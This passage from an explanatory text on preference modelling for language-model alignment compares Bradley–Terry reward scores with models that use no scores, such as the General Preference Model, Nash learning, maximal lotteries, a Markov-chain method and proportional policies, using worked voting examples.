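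The opening example isn't symmetric, because 70% of people are 1.2 above the average of −0.2 and 30% are 2.8 below it. The sign estimator would follow the 52.6% majority and choose A, even though A has the lower average utility.

Anonymous comparisons of A and B alone cannot show that utility gaps are asymmetric, because a symmetric population can produce any win rate strictly between 0 and 1. When three or more responses are compared, a majority cycle would rule out symmetric gaps, since under symmetry the majority prefers the response with higher average utility. But the absence of a cycle does not show that the gaps are symmetric. In the 20–80 example, every win rate is the same as if everyone were indifferent, and a population of indifferent people is symmetric.

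The data can reveal more if the developer can change a response gradually. Suppose A differs from B only in having more detail, and each person's utility changes in proportion to the amount added. The opening population would then choose as follows:

| Share of the extra detail added | Average utility gap | Win rate over B |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | −0.02 | 49.5% |
| Half | −0.10 | 49.0% |
| All | −0.20 | 52.6% |

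Small changes give the right answer because the logistic function is almost straight near zero, so for small gaps the win rate is about ½ plus a quarter of the average gap. The reversal between half and all of the detail also shows that the population is asymmetric, because a symmetric one would favour the same side at every step. Small differences also let single comparisons identify people's average weights in the random-coefficients model, even when those weights aren't symmetric.

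Recovering average utility this way takes a lot of data. It takes about 43,000 comparisons for a win rate of 49.5% to be two standard errors below 50%. If a few people have very large utility gaps, as in the diluted populations, the changes must be even smaller, and there is no upper limit on the number of comparisons needed.

The approach also depends on utility changing in proportion to the feature. If the 30% object only when the detail includes an insulting remark, small additions that leave it out would appear to benefit everyone. The approach also requires some noise in people's choices. If people noticed every difference and never made mistakes, A would win 70% of comparisons however little detail the developer added, and the labels would contain no information about who cared more.

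## Preference models without scores

Methods for recovering average utility assume that people's choices come from utilities. A developer can assume less by modelling win rates directly, requiring only that P(y ≻ y' | x) and P(y' ≻ y | x) sum to one. Such a model can represent any table of win rates, including one with a majority cycle.

The most direct version is a language model that reads the prompt and both responses and predicts which response people prefer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, point out two drawbacks. Swapping the order of the responses can change the prediction, so the predicted probabilities that each response beats the other may not sum to one, and shuffling the order during training only partly fixes this. The method is also slow, because comparing every pair among sixteen responses means running the model 120 times, or 240 times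 to cover both orders, whereas a reward model runs once per response.

### Responses as vectors

Zhang and colleagues' General Preference Model, first released in 2024, also reads each response once, but gives it a vector instead of a score. In the simplest version the vector has two components, (a, b), and the log-odds that people prefer y to y' are

log [ P(y ≻ y' | x) / P(y' ≻ y | x) ] = a·b' − b·a'.

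Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the log-odds, so the two win rates sum to one. If b is 1 for every response, the log-odds are a − a', which is the Bradley–Terry model with a as the score.

The right-hand side also equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from the first to the second. A response therefore beats any other whose vector lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. Three vectors at 0°, 120° and 240° form a cycle. If each has a length of about 0.89, each response beats the next with probability 2/3, as in Condorcet's example. Bradley–Terry vectors all lie on the line b = 1, so they span less than half a turn and can't form a cycle.

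Vectors with two components can reproduce the win rates among any three responses, but not those among every set of four. For ten responses, they have 17 free parameters to fit 45 win rates, while Bradley–Terry has nine. Longer vectors add more terms of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with 2n components can reproduce any table of win rates among n responses, provided no win rate is 0 or 1.

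On four artificial datasets with built-in cycles, the model predicted every preference correctly, while Bradley–Terry models were correct on between 50% and 63%. The paper describes the Bradley–Terry results as random guessing, but a score can match two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so the highest accuracy these models could reach is about 67%.

On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small language model as the base and from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. Cycles can't explain this improvement, because RewardBench uses separate pairs of responses, and scores could in principle order every pair correctly. The extra components may have helped the network learn.

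The benefit for trained policies is less clear. Zhang and colleagues trained policies with the General Preference Model and with a Bradley–Terry model in twelve matched settings, and an AI judge compared their answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The General Preference Model gave the higher win rate in all twelve settings, but the lower one in ten of them after a correction for length. In one setting, the policy trained with it averaged 3,249 tokens per answer, against 1,969 for the Bradley–Terry policy, so the judge's bias toward long answers may account for much of the apparent gain.

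### Choosing a policy as a game

A table of win rates doesn't by itself determine which policy is best. One option is to maximise the policy's win rate against a fixed opponent, such as the reference policy. This brings back a single score per response, its Borda score, which is its average win rate against the opponent's fixed distribution of responses.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, lets the opponent adapt. Let P(π ≻ π' | x) be the probability that a random person prefers a response drawn from policy π to one drawn from π'. Nash learning looks for

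max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π' | x).

An opponent can always copy a policy and win half the time, so no policy can guarantee a win rate above ½. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that some policy guarantees ½. The solution is therefore a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

Voting theorists had already studied this solution as the maximal lottery, which Germain Kreweras introduced in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed. A maximal lottery is a distribution over responses whose average majority margin, P(y ≻ y' | x) − P(y' ≻ y | x), is at least zero against every alternative. Since the margin is twice the win rate minus one, this means winning at least half the time on average against each alternative. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove the link to Nash learning and recommend replacing RLHF with maximal lotteries.

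In Condorcet's example, suppose the policy gives y1, y2 and y3 with probabilities p1, p2 and p3. Its win rates against opponents that always give y1, y2 or y3 are

½ + (p3 − p2)/6, ½ + (p1 − p3)/6 and ½ + (p2 − p1)/6.

These average ½, so the lowest can reach ½ only if all three are equal. The solution is to give each response with probability ⅓.

When the win rates in a cycle are unequal, the Nash policy gives the responses unequal probabilities. Suppose y1 beats y2 55% of the time, y2 beats y3 60% and y3 beats y1 70%. Each response's probability is then proportional to the margin between the other two, which gives 29% for y1, 57% for y2 and 14% for y3. The least likely response, y3, has the highest Borda score because it beats y1 by a wide margin, but it loses to y2, the response the policy gives most often.

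If there is a Condorcet winner, the Nash learning solution always gives it. A policy that always gives the winner has a win rate of at least ½ against any opponent. Any other policy sometimes gives a response that loses to the winner, so its win rate is below ½ against an opponent that always gives the winner. Liu, Long and colleagues prove the converse, that if there is no Condorcet winner and there are no exact ties, the solution always mixes at least three responses.

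Nash learning would therefore always answer blue in the earlier colour example. In the example with three summary lengths, it would always produce the medium summary, even though that summary has low average utility.

These results ignore the KL penalty. With a penalty of weight τ, the solution satisfies

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( P(y ≻ π | x)/τ ),

so each response's win rate against the policy itself takes the place of a score. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and the reference policy gives them equally often. The policy gives A 73% of the time if τ is 0.1, and more than 99.99% of the time if τ is 0.01.

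Exact copies of a response don't affect the total probability of the answer they share. But *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* warns that near-copies can change the lottery, however close they are. For example, suppose A beats B 50.1% of the time. Then add a near-copy of A that beats A 50.1% of the time but loses to B by the same margin. The three responses form a cycle with equal margins, and B's probability rises from zero to one third.

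### Errors in the estimated win rates

Developers have only estimates of the win rates. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines which properties of Nash learning survive when a distorted win rate replaces the true one. Nash learning still selects a Condorcet winner when the estimates get the size of a majority wrong, as long as they are on the correct side of 50%, because the argument above uses only which side of 50% each win rate is on.

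That can still be hard to achieve when two responses are nearly tied. With 100 labels, a response that truly wins 51% of the time gets fewer than half the votes about 38% of the time. If those are the only two responses, the policy then switches entirely to the less preferred one.

When there is no Condorcet winner, a natural requirement is that the policy stay within the Smith set, the smallest group of responses that each beat every response outside it. Shi and colleagues prove that, for smooth distortions, this also requires the two estimated win rates for each pair to sum to one.

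Suppose y1, y2 and y3 form a cycle with win rates of 60%, and each beats y4 52% of the time. A model predicts the winner of every pair correctly, but within the cycle it estimates a win rate of 55% for the winner of each pair and 30% for the loser. It estimates that y4 wins 47% of the time against each of the others. By these estimates, each response in the cycle wins only 45% of the time against an even mixture of the three, if a response matched against itself counts as half a win. Always giving y4 guarantees 47%, so the calculation selects y4, even though it actually loses to every other response.

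Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use don't guarantee that the probability of preferring one response to another and the probability of the reverse sum to one. The General Preference Model does guarantee this. The method proposed with it maximises log-odds instead of win rates, and in the full two-player game this change also keeps the policy within the Smith set.

The probabilities within a cycle are less robust. If a developer estimates one of the three win rates in Condorcet's example as 60% instead of 67%, the solution moves from an even split to 38%, 38% and 23%. Shi and colleagues also prove that no smooth payoff based on win rates can guarantee a unique solution equal to a chosen target distribution, even if the Bradley–Terry model holds.

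### Moving from each response to a better one

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, find it unclear whether planning for a worst-case opponent is the right aim. Their alternative starts with a response and repeatedly replaces it, favouring responses that people prefer to the current one. The probability of moving from y to y' is proportional to

π_ref(y' | x) · exp( U(y', y) ),

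where U(y', y) increases with people's preference for y' over y. The log-odds are one choice. After many steps, the chance of being at each response settles down, and this long-run distribution is the policy.

When U is the log-odds and the reference policy is uniform, the chain in Condorcet's example moves from y1 to y3 with probability 57%, moves to y2 with probability 14%, and stays at y1 with probability 29%. The transitions from y2 and y3 follow the same pattern, so the long-run distribution again gives each response a third. If U is a difference between scores, the current response doesn't affect where the chain goes next, so a single step gives the RLHF policy.

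Koriyama and Liang prove that the chain converges faster the closer U is to such a difference. They also show that, for small departures, the chain and Nash learning with a KL penalty make the same correction to the RLHF policy, up to much smaller terms. The cycle with win rates of 55%, 60% and 70% is not especially close to a score model, but the policies are still similar:

| Method | y1 | y2 | y3 |
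|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, no penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Nash learning, no penalty | 29% | 57% | 14% |
| RLHF with penalty | 27% | 35% | 38% |
| Nash learning with penalty | 27% | 37% | 36% |
| Markov chain | 27% | 37% | 36% |

The last three rows use an even reference policy and a penalty weight of 1, and both methods without scores use log-odds. The penalty matters far more here than the choice between a score and a table of win rates.

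Koriyama and Liang also suggest running the chain while someone uses the model, replacing a rejected response with one that most people prefer to it. In Condorcet's example, a person would find their favourite in two tries on average, compared with three if the system kept drawing at random. But drawing at random without repeating rejected responses would also take two. Their numerical comparison of the policies used 20 simulated responses, so it doesn't show how well the method works for language models.

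### Matching the shares of first choices

When there are only two responses and 51% of people prefer one, Nash learning always chooses that one. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim instead to give each response about as often as people rank it first. Anonymous comparisons don't identify those shares, but they put an upper bound on each. Everyone who ranks y first will choose it over any alternative, so their share can't exceed y's lowest win rate, u(y). The method gives each response y a probability proportional to u(y).

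In the colour example, blue's lowest win rate is 60%, red's is 40% and green's is 0%. These already sum to 100%, so the policy gives blue 60% of the time and red 40%, matching the first choices. It also matches them in Condorcet's example.

An exact match isn't always possible. Kim and colleagues describe two populations in which y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3 and y1 beats y3, each two thirds of the time:

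| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choices, population 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| First choices, population 2 | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Policy for both | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Dividing 1 by the sum of the lowest win rates gives 75% here, which guarantees that every group gets its favourite at least 75% as often as its size would justify, whichever population is the real one. In population 2, though, a quarter of the answers are nobody's first choice.

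The calculation assumes that everyone answers according to a fixed ranking. If everyone thinks A is better than B but chooses it only 73% of the time, the method selects B 27% of the time, even though nobody prefers it.

Proportional policies also limit what a group can gain by lying. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, three groups of nearly equal size have different favourite responses. Under Nash learning, one group can raise the probability of its favourite from 0% to almost 100% by misreporting how it ranks the other two. Under Kim and colleagues' method, a group that makes up a third of the population can never raise that probability above 67%.

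Proportionality lowers the win rate, because no method can be proportional and also always choose a Condorcet winner. Kim and colleagues tested this trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The RLHF policy beat a random choice of film 78% of the time and the Nash policy 77%, but some groups never got their favourite. The proportional policy won only 60% of the time, but gave every group its favourite at least 49% as often as the group's size would justify. An adjustable setting moves the policy between proportionality and choosing a single response. In tests on a language model with preferences labelled by GPT-4.1, the differences from DPO were much smaller.

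### What dropping the score buys

A model without scores can represent majority cycles and other patterns of win rates that don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. Combined with Nash learning, it also keeps a large win over a weak response from outweighing a direct loss to a strong one, as happened with red and blue.

A preference model without scores cannot be used to identify anything about user types beyond what the win rates determine. Nash learning, the Markov chain and the proportional method each treat the earlier population, which is split between the rankings abc and cba, as if everyone in it were indifferent.

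Preference models without scores also still omit strength of preference. In the previous section's opening example, Nash learning would always output A, even though a minority's strong preference for B gives B the higher average utility.

Unseen pairs are harder to predict without a score. An unrestricted table of win rates gives no prediction for them. The General Preference Model gives one, but even its two-component version can fit any win rate for A over C, whatever the win rates of A over B and B over C. The prediction therefore comes from what the network has learned about similar texts.

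A mixed policy doesn't serve each group well either. In Condorcet's example, the even mixture gives everyone their first choice a third of the time and their last choice equally often. Always giving y1 would produce the same proportions across the population, but the same people would get their last choice every time. An assistant that knew each user's type could give everyone their first choice, but a better model of the pooled comparisons would not provide that information about the user.

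### The case for keeping scores

Bradley–Terry has far fewer parameters than an unrestricted table. When labels are scarce, a slightly wrong model with few parameters can predict better than a flexible one.

Scores also make training simpler. A developer can fit a reward model once and then optimise a policy against a fixed target, whereas in Nash learning the target changes with the policy. A linear program can solve the game for a short list of responses, but a language model has to train against its own outputs. Koriyama and Liang note that the final policy usually needs an extra penalty for moving away from the previous one in order to converge. Each update then requires sampling from a blend of two policies, which is difficult in practice. Their chain avoids this but needs a model that can generate a replacement for any given response.

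The benefit depends on how often scores lead to the wrong choice. In the votes on language models discussed earlier, departures from Bradley–Terry were small and every dataset had a Condorcet winner. There is too little evidence to know whether the same holds for responses to a single prompt.

The data needed to measure cycles directly would also let a developer check whether a general preference model predicts held-out labels better than Bradley–Terry. If the improvement is negligible and the highest-scoring responses also win their direct comparisons, the Bradley–Terry score is adequate for choosing between those responses.
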